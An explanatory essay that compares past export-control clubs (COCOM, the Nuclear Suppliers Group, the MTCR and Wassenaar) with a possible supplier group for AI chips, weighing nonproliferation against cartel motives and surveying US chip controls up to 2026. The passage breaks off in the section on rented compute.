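# Export-control clubs as models for joint control of AI chips: nonproliferation, cartel, or both

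## What a supplier group is, and why AI chips might have one

A supplier group is a club of states that make the same sensitive technology and agree on common limits on exporting it. Each member applies those limits through its own law. Western states formed the first such club, COCOM, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and later groups covered nuclear equipment, missiles and conventional arms. Advanced AI chips may be the next technology to have a supplier group, because the firms that make the chips and the firms that build the chipmaking machines are in a handful of countries. The governments of those countries can largely decide who may build a big AI cluster, a data centre where many thousands of chips work together.

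The United Arab Emirates faced this power in 2025. It had the capital and energy for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, but the plan depended on a deal with Washington to import 500,000 advanced chips a year from Nvidia, the American company that leads in their design (Egan, *Global Compute and National Security*, 2025). If the few governments in Washington's position agreed among themselves whom to supply, would their agreement resemble the control of bomb materials or the control of a market? The answer matters because most governments support joint control of bomb materials, but most of them prosecute companies that carve up a market.

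### The vocabulary of export control

Export controls are the rules states use to regulate trade in military goods and certain dual-use goods, according to a 2026 briefing by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Dual-use goods have civilian and military uses. Carbon fibre, for example, goes into bicycle frames and missile casings. An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. A Japanese firm with an order from Pakistan for a sensitive machine tool must apply to the Japanese government for a licence before shipping it. A control list sets out which items need a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list includes the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium.

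Besides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the clubs now operating are the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related dual-use goods (1996). All are informal and decide by consensus. Bromley and Maletta stress that the clubs' controls are meant not to single out countries. Members agree on which items to control and on criteria for refusing a sale, and in principle any buyer can meet or fail those criteria.

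Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading, as when suppliers withhold enrichment equipment from a state that may want a nuclear bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to AI, likening AI chips to uranium and calling on states to keep the chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

A cartel is an agreement among suppliers to limit supply, divide customers or keep out rivals for their own benefit. The usual example is OPEC, whose members set oil production quotas to keep the price up. The rivals that matter most here are challengers, meaning states or firms outside the leading group that could catch up if they had access to the technology. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is one such challenger. It released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's comparable o1, and Egan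 quotes its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem has never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

Three more terms describe how clubs can fail. Undercutting is when one member approves a sale that another has refused, such as the export of a reactor part. An outside supplier makes the technology but does not belong to the club, as would be true of the Chinese firm Huawei if the United States and its allies formed a chip club. Officials use the term foreign availability when a buyer can get a comparable item from an outside supplier, which weakens the case for controlling that item.

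### Why compute invites control

The chips that train and run AI systems, and the data centres built from them, are usually called compute. Egan treats compute as the best point of control because it is physical and comes from a narrow, specialised supply chain, whereas algorithms and know-how travel in files and in people's heads. Compute is also bulky and uses a lot of power. The world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

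Chips can also be counted, up to a point. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, measures the world's stock of AI chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Its total stood above 15 million in January 2026, and by May *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put it at around 20 million. Epoch AI estimates these totals from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' work. The estimates show the size of the stock and roughly who owns it, but not where each chip is. To find that out, Hendrycks and colleagues propose monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and building location features into the chips.

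The narrowness of the chain is the stronger part of the argument, and it shows at each step.

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 and holds about 83 per cent of the wider lithography market. The machines would be hard to copy because a rival would have to reproduce a network of more than 5,000 specialised suppliers, according to the analyst Jeff Koch, cited in The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. The Japanese firm Canon is trying an alternative that stamps the patterns on instead of projecting them.

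The monopoly covers only one generation of machine, though. No EUV system has gone to China since the Dutch government withdrew permission in 2019, but Chinese plants had acquired an estimated 343 of the older immersion machines by early 2026. Both facts come from *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* (2026), a report on ASML's business in China by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The older machines can produce fairly advanced chips with repeated exposures. In October 2026 a Chinese company also showed a prototype EUV light source and claimed that 90 per cent of it was domestically made. ASML's chief executive maintains that China remains very far behind. He may well be right, but he also has an interest in reassuring customers and shareholders.

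**Fabrication.** Most companies that design chips have no factory and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover all contract-made chips, including the old, cheap ones in household appliances, so TSMC's share of production on the advanced processes that AI chips require is probably higher.

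**High-bandwidth memory.** An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers place stacks of very fast memory right beside it. Three firms supply this memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 and the American firm Micron 18 for the second quarter of 2026 (the sum is 101 because of rounding), and lists no Chinese producer. In ordinary memory, China's CXMT increased its share from 4 to 10 per cent in a year, then slipped to 9 in the third quarter. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports Counterpoint's view that CXMT could lose more share as the Korean firms begin to ship the next generation of high-bandwidth memory.

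American companies lead the design of AI chips, though Nvidia's share depends on which chips are counted. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, puts Nvidia's share at over 60 per cent of the computing power in all AI chips, with Google and Amazon supplying most of the rest. Gizmodo puts the share of Nvidia's competitors at only 10 per cent, because it counts only graphics processors and omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers that together account for the large majority of AI compute, and all of them except Huawei are American.

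Most finished chips go to a few very large cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. China's share is less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives about 11 per cent from the same database by measuring electrical power instead of performance, and *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, shows 15 per cent. Less efficient chips draw more power for the same work, which would explain some of the difference.

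A club's members would be states, so the figures are more useful when regrouped by country. The fabrication and memory shares are based on sales, and the design and ownership shares on computing power.

| Step | Leading state | China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Netherlands, 100% | No machine on the market |
| Contract fabrication, Q2 2026 | Taiwan, 76% (TSMC and the smaller UMC) | 5.4% (SMIC) |
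| High-bandwidth memory, Q2 2026 | South Korea, 83% | None listed |
| AI chip design | United States, over 60% from Nvidia alone | Huawei, with no significant sales abroad |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | United States, 71% with five companies | 5% to 15%, depending on the measure |

Four governments lead the five steps, but none leads all five. The United States designs the chips and owns most of the finished product, but its designers depend on a Taiwanese manufacturer, Korean memory and a Dutch machine. The practical reason to consider a club is that a state trying to close the supply chain alone would need the others to cooperate, or some means of compelling them.

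### Where chips differ from uranium and missiles

AI chips differ from weapons materials in several ways, the first being that they have many more customers. Few buyers have any use for a missile engine, but AI chips go to the big cloud companies, dozens of smaller ones and ordinary enterprises that want their own machines. About 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what the company calls "sovereign AI", projects backed by governments outside the United States but mostly owned by companies, as Epoch AI notes. A licensing office can study each order for centrifuges, but with millions of chips a year it has to work by categories and thresholds, and it will wrongly block some sales and wrongly allow others. A few large customers take most of the supply, which makes this less of a problem.

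AI chips also improve quickly. By January 2026 Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from the B300, and less than a tenth from the H100, the chip now used as the unit for measuring the world's stock. Total AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. Software improves too, and Egan cites research in which the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves roughly every eight months. At these rates, over two years the world's capacity would grow about elevenfold and the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall to an eighth, so the share of world compute needed for that ability would shrink almost ninetyfold. Both trends might slow. But bomb designers never cut their need for enriched uranium nearly that fast, and a threshold that catches only dangerous clusters this year will soon catch many harmless ones, or miss dangerous ones if officials raise it.

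A limit on chips can therefore delay a given capability more easily than it can prevent it permanently. But at the frontier, each advance still takes more compute than the last, as Egan stresses, and a buyer without chips stays behind for as long as the shortage lasts.

Chips can also be used remotely. A state that wants missile engines has to take delivery of them, and export law has traditionally applied at the border. A developer can rent a cluster on another continent, upload its data and download the trained model without any chip crossing a border. This is ordinary practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their own compute from cloud companies. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, a company with headquarters in one country may build in another, so its nationality doesn't settle where its machines are. But a supplier that rents out chips can watch for suspicious activity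 and cut a customer off, whereas a seller of uranium loses most of that control once the goods have shipped.

Finally, almost all use of AI chips appears to be civilian. They run search features, chatbots and many kinds of internal company tasks, and You estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers. The evidence on military use is indirect, mainly that nearly all known owners are commercial. Uranium also has a large civilian trade, in reactor fuel, so the nuclear suppliers have had to deal with the overlap between civilian and military use from the start. Their position is easier in one respect, because ordinary reactor fuel cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, which takes special equipment. A chip that ranks search results can help design a weapon without any alteration, and an inspector looking at it would see no difference.

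### The possible answers

An agreement among the chip-making states could be a nonproliferation measure, in which members give up sales to keep a dangerous capability from those likely to misuse it and apply the same test to every buyer. It could instead be a cartel, in which members refuse to sell to any challenger, dangerous or not, because it threatens their lead, and keep the profits and influence that come with that lead.

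A supplier group could also be both a nonproliferation tool and a cartel. Bromley and Maletta describe the American restrictions on China since 2018 as a means both to hold back Chinese military capability and to preserve US technological leadership. The two purposes might also be linked, if the advantage members gain from a closed market persuades them to keep dangerous buyers out.

A club could also be neither a nonproliferation tool nor a cartel. It might leak so badly that it didn't keep chips from anyone or protect anyone's lead. Its members might also treat the controls as something to trade away. Bromley and Maletta report that the Trump administration has already used export controls as a bargaining tool in its trade negotiations with China.

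## How the four supplier groups work

Much of the difference between a nonproliferation pact and a cartel lies in the rules on which buyers the members refuse, who makes that decision, and what stops one member from taking a sale that another has turned down. COCOM, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement differ on all these points. They share informality, national enforcement and consensus, which began with COCOM, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for the US Congress. Officials in all four spend much of their time exchanging information and drafting detailed lists, and a single objection can stop a change to a list.

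Governments accept this partly because of foreign availability and partly, in Casey's account, because a control costs the country imposing it more when a foreign competitor fills the order. If Germany refuses a licence for a machine tool and a Swiss firm sells the buyer an equivalent, Germany loses the sale and the buyer still gets the tool. A joint refusal solves both problems. But it solves them equally well for members who fear that the buyer will build a bomb and for members who want to stay ahead of a competitor, so coordination alone is not evidence of either motive.

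### COCOM, 1949 to 1994

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, grew out of American worries in the late 1940s that trade was helping the Soviet economy and, through it, the Soviet military. By 1949 British and French officials shared this concern, particularly once they learned of Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. They took the lead in negotiating a common list with other European governments. American officials welcomed this because they thought an agreement was more likely if the British led. By January 1950 nine governments had agreed on lists and set up two bodies. A Consultative Group of senior officials was supposed to make policy but rarely met. The Coordinating Committee, staffed by experts from each country, was in effect always in session. COCOM eventually had 17 members: the NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

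The committee targeted the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies, China and other communist states. For a time, China faced a separate, much stricter embargo called ChinCom, which Western governments adopted in response to its part in the Korean War, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

COCOM had three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list held dual-use items, such as computers and machine tools, and members disagreed about the purpose of embargoing them. American policymakers often wanted to stop all trade with the Soviet bloc to slow its economic development. The Europeans depended more on that trade and wanted to withhold only goods with a clear military purpose. The Korean War briefly united the members behind a broad embargo, but by the mid-1950s the Europeans had pressed the committee into releasing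 a number of goods, and the narrower approach generally prevailed for the next forty years. The members never quite settled whether they were keeping weapons technology from an enemy or holding back a rival's whole economy, although in practice they mostly did the former.

Suppose a West German company wanted to sell a listed computer to a factory in Czechoslovakia in 1980. The company applied to its government in Bonn. For some controlled goods, Bonn could approve the sale and notify the other members. For the most advanced goods, it had to ask the committee for a "general exception", which required every other member's consent. Each member thus had a veto over its allies' exports, a power that no later club has given its members. The United States' partners noticed that it both requested and vetoed more exceptions than anyone else. Casey also describes a formal rule against undercutting,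 which barred members from licensing a product for a particular country once another member had refused to do so.

The members kept all of this secret. The American government acknowledged COCOM's existence only in 1953, to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were doing too little, and the committee never published its lists. Scholars had to reconstruct them by comparing the members' national lists. Secrecy helped European governments whose voters might have objected to an open embargo, and it let them deny to Moscow that the embargo existed. It also left buyers with no published standard to meet. A Czechoslovak factory manager could not have found out what assurances would win a licence, and for the most sensitive goods, no assurance may have been enough.

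COCOM had no treaty and no penalties of its own. Exporters who broke its rules were punished, if at all, by their own governments or by the United States, which in the 1980s imposed sanctions on the Japanese firm Toshiba and a Norwegian company over machine tools for the Soviet Union. The United States was also the only one of the 17 members to control re-exports, according to Galeev and Sastry. A French buyer who wanted to resell an American computer to Poland needed permission from Washington as well as from Paris. This was an early case of extraterritorial control, in which a state licenses sales made from other countries because the goods contain its technology or were made with it.

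Members stayed in COCOM even though it cost them sales and could not compel them to stay. Casey, following the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, attributes this largely to information. In the committee, each government could see what the others were willing to embargo and judge whether its own sacrifice was worth making. A French minister who turned away an order had less reason to fear that Italy would quietly take it. Where the full membership could not agree, the United States made side arrangements with the most important suppliers. From 1984 it coordinated supercomputer controls with Japan, and later with Canada, that went beyond COCOM's own.

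After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of the allies came to see COCOM as an obstacle to bringing Russia and its neighbours into the world economy. The members agreed in 1993 to dissolve it, and it stopped work on 31 March 1994.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The nuclear suppliers started from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all other parties to forgo nuclear weapons. Article III.2 allows parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. These are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

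The NPT did not define "especially designed or prepared", and a lax supplier could have used the gap to win customers. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on an interpretation. A history of this Zangger Committee in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) says the aim was to set rules for exports "on a basis of fair commercial competition". That meant no supplier should win an order by waiving inspections that its competitors required. The committee produced the trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

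In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Zangger Committee could not easily respond alone, because its task was to interpret the treaty, and France, a major supplier, had not joined it either. So in 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London. Others joined them, and in January 1978 fifteen states sent a common set of guidelines to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) lists the United States and France as senders alongside the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. At the time, Western governments were using COCOM to deny advanced computers to those four communist states.

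The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) gives the members' own account of the group's present rules. The trigger list covers reactors; plants for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and making heavy water; and the related equipment and technology. A company that wants to sell a power reactor to a state without nuclear weapons applies to its own government. Before approving the sale, that government needs formal assurances from the buyer's government, including a promise not to use the reactor for nuclear explosives. The buyer must have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the new reactor. It must also protect the plant against theft and ask the supplier's consent before passing the most sensitive items to a third country. Suppliers are to take particular care over enrichment and reprocessing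 technology, because a state that has it can make its own bomb material.

A supplier can still refuse a buyer that meets all of these conditions. Since 1994 members have also followed the Non-Proliferation Principle, under which a government approves a transfer only if it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The principle is meant for the rare state that has signed the treaty but may not intend to comply with it. Because it relies on the supplier's judgement, it leaves some room for politics.

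The Nuclear Suppliers Group has required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities only since 1992. The group was inactive between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) argues from newly released archives that the suppliers left the group incomplete in the 1970s and finished it only in the 1990s, and attributes the delay to France. The suppliers resumed work partly because of the discovery that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that were on no country's nuclear control list and used them to build equipment that was listed.

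The members responded with a second list, for dual-use goods. The trigger list is illustrative, so an item can fall under it without an exact entry. Entries on the dual-use list are definitive and narrow, and members include only items they consider "significant" and "controllable". The procedure for dual-use goods is also looser. A member that refuses to sell an item notifies the others, who agree to consult it before approving the same sale but may still go ahead. In 2004 the group added a catch-all rule, which lets a government stop the export of an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a weapons programme.

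The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, which meet once a year in plenary and decide by consensus. It has no secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork, and the United States runs the computer system members use to share information. The group's guidelines are not legally binding. In 2005 the members set up a procedure for suspending supplies to a buyer that breaks its safeguards agreement, but they have no comparable procedure for a member that makes a sale it shouldn't. In that case, the other members can call a meeting and object.

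The members deny that they form a cartel, writing that their group "does not have a mechanism for limiting supply" and takes no collective decisions on licences. This is correct as a description of the procedure. Nobody sets quotas or divides up customers, and the conditions of sale apply to members too, most of whom import much of their nuclear equipment. The members add that almost all their refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, though they give no figures. Still, a common condition of sale limits supply to anyone who cannot or will not meet it. From 1992 this condition shut India, Pakistan and Israel out of most nuclear trade, and India regained access only through a special exemption in 2008.

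When a state applies to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, members consider whether it can supply listed items, has export controls in its own law, and belongs to and complies with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. Admission requires consensus. China joined in 2004. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, members have turned down India and Pakistan each time they applied because neither belongs to the NPT. A state outside the group can also declare that it will follow the guidelines. India, Pakistan, Israel, Jordan, Namibia and the United Arab Emirates have done so, but this gives them no rights in the group.

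### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany set up the MTCR in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. In 1993 the members extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. There is no missile equivalent of the NPT, and no agency inspects missile factories, so the members had no safeguards to demand from buyers and instead based the controls on missile performance.

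Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres, as well as their major parts, such as complete stages. The usual explanation for these figures is that a simple early nuclear warhead would weigh about half a tonne, and that 300 kilometres is about the shortest distance that would matter strategically in a small theatre of war. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to Category I items, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. They rarely approve such sales, and only with binding undertakings from the buyer's government. They have also agreed not to authorise any transfer of Category I production facilities.

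Because a rocket flies farther with a lighter load, an exporter could try to keep under the line by advertising one favourable combination of payload and range. Officials therefore have to work out what the rocket could do with a different load. A simplified calculation shows how this goes. A rocket's final speed *v* depends on the speed of its exhaust *u*, and on its mass before and after it burns its fuel:

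v = u × ln(mass before ÷ mass after)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the rocket then coasts over a flat earth without air resistance, its greatest range is about v² ÷ g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.

A missile belongs in Category I if it can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, even if it is sold with a heavier warhead that shortens its range. For example, a hypothetical missile might weigh 1,500 kilograms without propellant or warhead, carry 2,400 kilograms of propellant and have an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. With the 1,000-kilogram warhead its manufacturer offers, its mass falls from 4,900 to 2,500 kilograms during the burn, a ratio of 1.96, so it reaches about 1,550 metres per second and flies about 244 kilometres. With a 500-kilogram warhead, its mass falls from 4,400 to 2,000 kilograms, a ratio of 2.2, so it reaches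 about 1,810 metres per second and flies about 335 kilometres, which puts it in Category I. A real assessment would allow for drag, burn time and the strength of the airframe, but the trade between payload and range works the same way.

The same test can also exclude a rocket from Category I. A rocket that carries 200 kilograms to 400 kilometres may fall short of 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. It then falls under Category II, which covers other systems with a range of 300 kilometres and many dual-use components and materials. Members decide on Category II exports case by case, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk of diversion. They refuse if they judge that the buyer intends the item for a weapon of mass destruction.

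A launcher that can put a satellite into orbit can generally also deliver a warhead, so the presumption of denial covers space rockets as well. Members state in their guidelines that they do not intend to hinder national space programmes, provided these cannot contribute to the delivery of weapons of mass destruction. Because space launchers can contribute to it, this condition weakens the assurance considerably. A country that wants satellites may find it hard to buy a rocket, but it can pay a member to launch them, much as a developer may rent a cluster without owning its chips.

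Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) make decisions about the regime by consensus, but each member decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. Members tell one another when they refuse a licence, and they consult before approving a sale that another member has denied. France serves as their point of contact. The regime has no penalties of its own, but a 1990 American statute provides for sanctions on foreign companies that trade improperly in MTCR items.

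The regime admits new members by consensus. It grew from seven members to 29 by 1997 and now has 35. Casey quotes a 1997 assessment that Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa had all been targets of the regime before they joined. China applied in the 2000s, but the members did not admit it because of doubts about its missile-related sales. SIPRI reports that China's interest then declined.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

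After COCOM closed, its former members still wanted some common controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. They negotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement with Russia and other formerly communist states, and it began work in 1996 with 33 members. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) gives its purpose as transparency and greater responsibility in transfers, to prevent "destabilising accumulations", meaning build-ups of arms large enough to upset a region's peace. The statement lists 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine, India and the United States.

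Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have substantial chip industries, as CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* points out, but they do not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States do. A Wassenaar decision about advanced processors would therefore leave out Taiwan, whose companies manufacture most of them.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep a munitions list and a dual-use list. The dual-use list has three tiers. Every item is on the basic list, some of those are also on a sensitive list, and some of the sensitive items are also on a very sensitive list. An item's tier mainly affects how much a member has to report. When a government blocks the sale of a basic item to a non-member, it can report the refusal together with others twice a year. For a sensitive item, it reports each refusal individually within 60 days, and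 it also reports approved sales twice a year. Members promise extreme vigilance in licensing very sensitive items, but each government still decides for itself.

Keeping the lists current takes up much of the members' time. In 2025 they rewrote the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and other items, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that they no longer considered militarily significant. The work is slow and technical, and since 2022 Russia has been able to block additions. Still, the European Union bases its common export law on the various clubs' lists, and SIPRI's researchers note that many non-members copy them.

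Under Wassenaar, only the exporting government has to approve a licence. If Japan refuses to sell a sensitive machine tool to a laboratory in a non-member country, Germany may still let a German supplier make the sale, whereas under COCOM Japan's refusal would have barred it. The worst consequence for Germany is that the other members find out. Casey writes that Germany would first have to consult Japan, but the arrangement's founding document, the Initial Elements, requires only that a member notify the others within 60 days after approving a sale essentially identical to one that another member has refused in the past three years.

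Members cannot force each other to comply, and CSIS links this weakness to the kinds of technology being controlled. Many technologies that look harmless have military uses, and governments hesitate to give up sales on those grounds. William Reinsch, a former American export-control official, has testified that agreement becomes difficult beyond a few items such as fissile material and stealth technology. American critics wanted something tougher from the start. John Holum, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM".

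### Named rivals and dangerous uses

The table sets the rules of the four clubs side by side.

| | COCOM | Nuclear Suppliers Group | MTCR | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | Nuclear weapons programmes; no named state | Missiles for weapons of mass destruction; no named state | Destabilising build-ups of arms; no named state |
| Decision rule | Unanimity on lists and on exceptions | Consensus on rules; each state licenses alone | Consensus on rules; each state licenses alone | Consensus on rules; each state licenses alone |
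| Binding force | Political only | Political only, beside a binding treaty | Political only | Political only |
| Sharing of refusals | Members voted jointly on requests for exceptions | Members report refusals of dual-use items | Members report refusals | Members report refusals, singly or in bulk |
| Undercutting | Forbidden | For dual-use items, only after consultation | Only after consultation | Allowed, with notice to the others |
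| Admission | Allies only; 17 at most | Suppliers that meet published criteria, by consensus; 48 | By consensus; 35 | Suppliers that meet published criteria, by consensus; 42 |

COCOM's members embargoed a known set of rivals, but the founders of the later groups explicitly denied targeting particular states. Wassenaar's members state that their arrangement is not "directed against any state or group of states" and will not impede "bona fide civil transactions". The nuclear suppliers want to ensure that peaceful trade "does not contribute to the proliferation of nuclear weapons", and in the IAEA circular they commit to "the neutrality of export controls".

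COCOM objected to Czechoslovakia's alliance with Moscow, so the country would have had to change sides to get off the list of targets. Opening its factories to inspectors would not have been enough. By contrast, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had all alarmed the nuclear suppliers, but each gave up its suspect activities and accepted safeguards, and by 1996 all three had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A cartel would have little reason to admit its challengers on such terms.

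The groups' declarations of neutrality call for some skepticism. India's nuclear test prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, though in their official history its members refer only to a "non-nuclear-weapon State". Wassenaar officially had no targets, but four countries were unofficial ones. At its founding, the American under-secretary of state Lynn Davis said that all the members had national policies against selling arms and sensitive military technology to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that Washington had insisted on this as a condition of membership. The condition was still narrower than COCOM's embargo. It applied to a few governments that nearly all members considered dangerous, and it covered transfers for military purposes, not the general economic development of a rival.

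The nuclear rules contain a more basic inequality. The demand for safeguards on every nuclear activity applies only to states without nuclear weapons, which leaves out the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, all members of the group that imposes it. The demand keeps other states from becoming nuclear powers without requiring the five to give up anything comparable, so a critic could fairly say that it protects a closed circle of weapon holders. However, reactors and fuel remain available to any state that accepts the conditions, and the exclusion rests on a treaty that most of the excluded states chose to sign.

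The later groups have weaker rules because they are open to more states. Casey borrows the political scientist Robert Keohane's distinction between institutions open to any state that accepts certain commitments and "restricted" ones, which are limited to a few states with common interests. Today's export-control clubs are open in principle. Keohane's examples of restricted institutions are NATO, a military alliance, and OPEC, an oil cartel, and Casey puts COCOM in the same class. COCOM's members could let one another veto their exports because there were at most 17 of them, nearly all in one alliance against a common enemy. Once Russia had joined Wassenaar, the same veto would have let it block American exports of goods such as lasers, and it's hard to imagine the United States agreeing to that.

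## The controls on AI compute as they stand

As of December 2026, the controls on AI compute are mostly American, and no supplier group yet decides who may have advanced AI chips. The Netherlands and Japan license exports of chipmaking tools under their own laws, and the United States has brought about twenty governments into a coalition called Pax Silica, but none of these partners has a vote on American licences.

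### The American chip rules up to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, introduced the first broad controls in October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and applied chiefly to China. BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips or to manufacture those "critical for military advantage".

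The controls bind many people and companies other than American exporters. A legal summary, Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), lists restrictions on Americans who work with controlled chips and chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world, and new "foreign direct product" rules, a form of extraterritorial control. TSMC, for example, makes chips in Taiwan with American equipment, so it may need Washington's permission to deliver an advanced chip to a buyer in Shanghai.

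BIS closed several gaps in October 2023. The 2022 test depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a designer could avoid the controls by slowing that connection without reducing the chip's computing power. BIS switched to performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because Chinese buyers had been routing orders through third countries.

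Licensing depends on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt needs the same licence as its parent in Shenzhen. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that this rule still applies worldwide, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the control list and claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made items, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports.

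The most ambitious American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, never came into operation. The Biden administration published it in its last days, in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and it sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners in the first tier would have had fairly free access, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo, in the third tier, would have had almost none. Most countries were in the second tier, which capped the computing power each could import under the main licensing routes. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which a thief would need to copy it.

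Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS formally withdrew it only in November 2026. Unlike the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, the rule contained quotas, but one government set them without agreement among suppliers.

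In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the controls on China itself. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers some applications case by case, if the seller meets certain conditions and the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B300 is too powerful. BIS justified the change by the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and leadership in AI, which is a broader aim than keeping chips from the Chinese military.

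### The limit on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import the best chips could often rent them in another country. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes Chinese companies renting capacity abroad, some of it in Southeast Asia.

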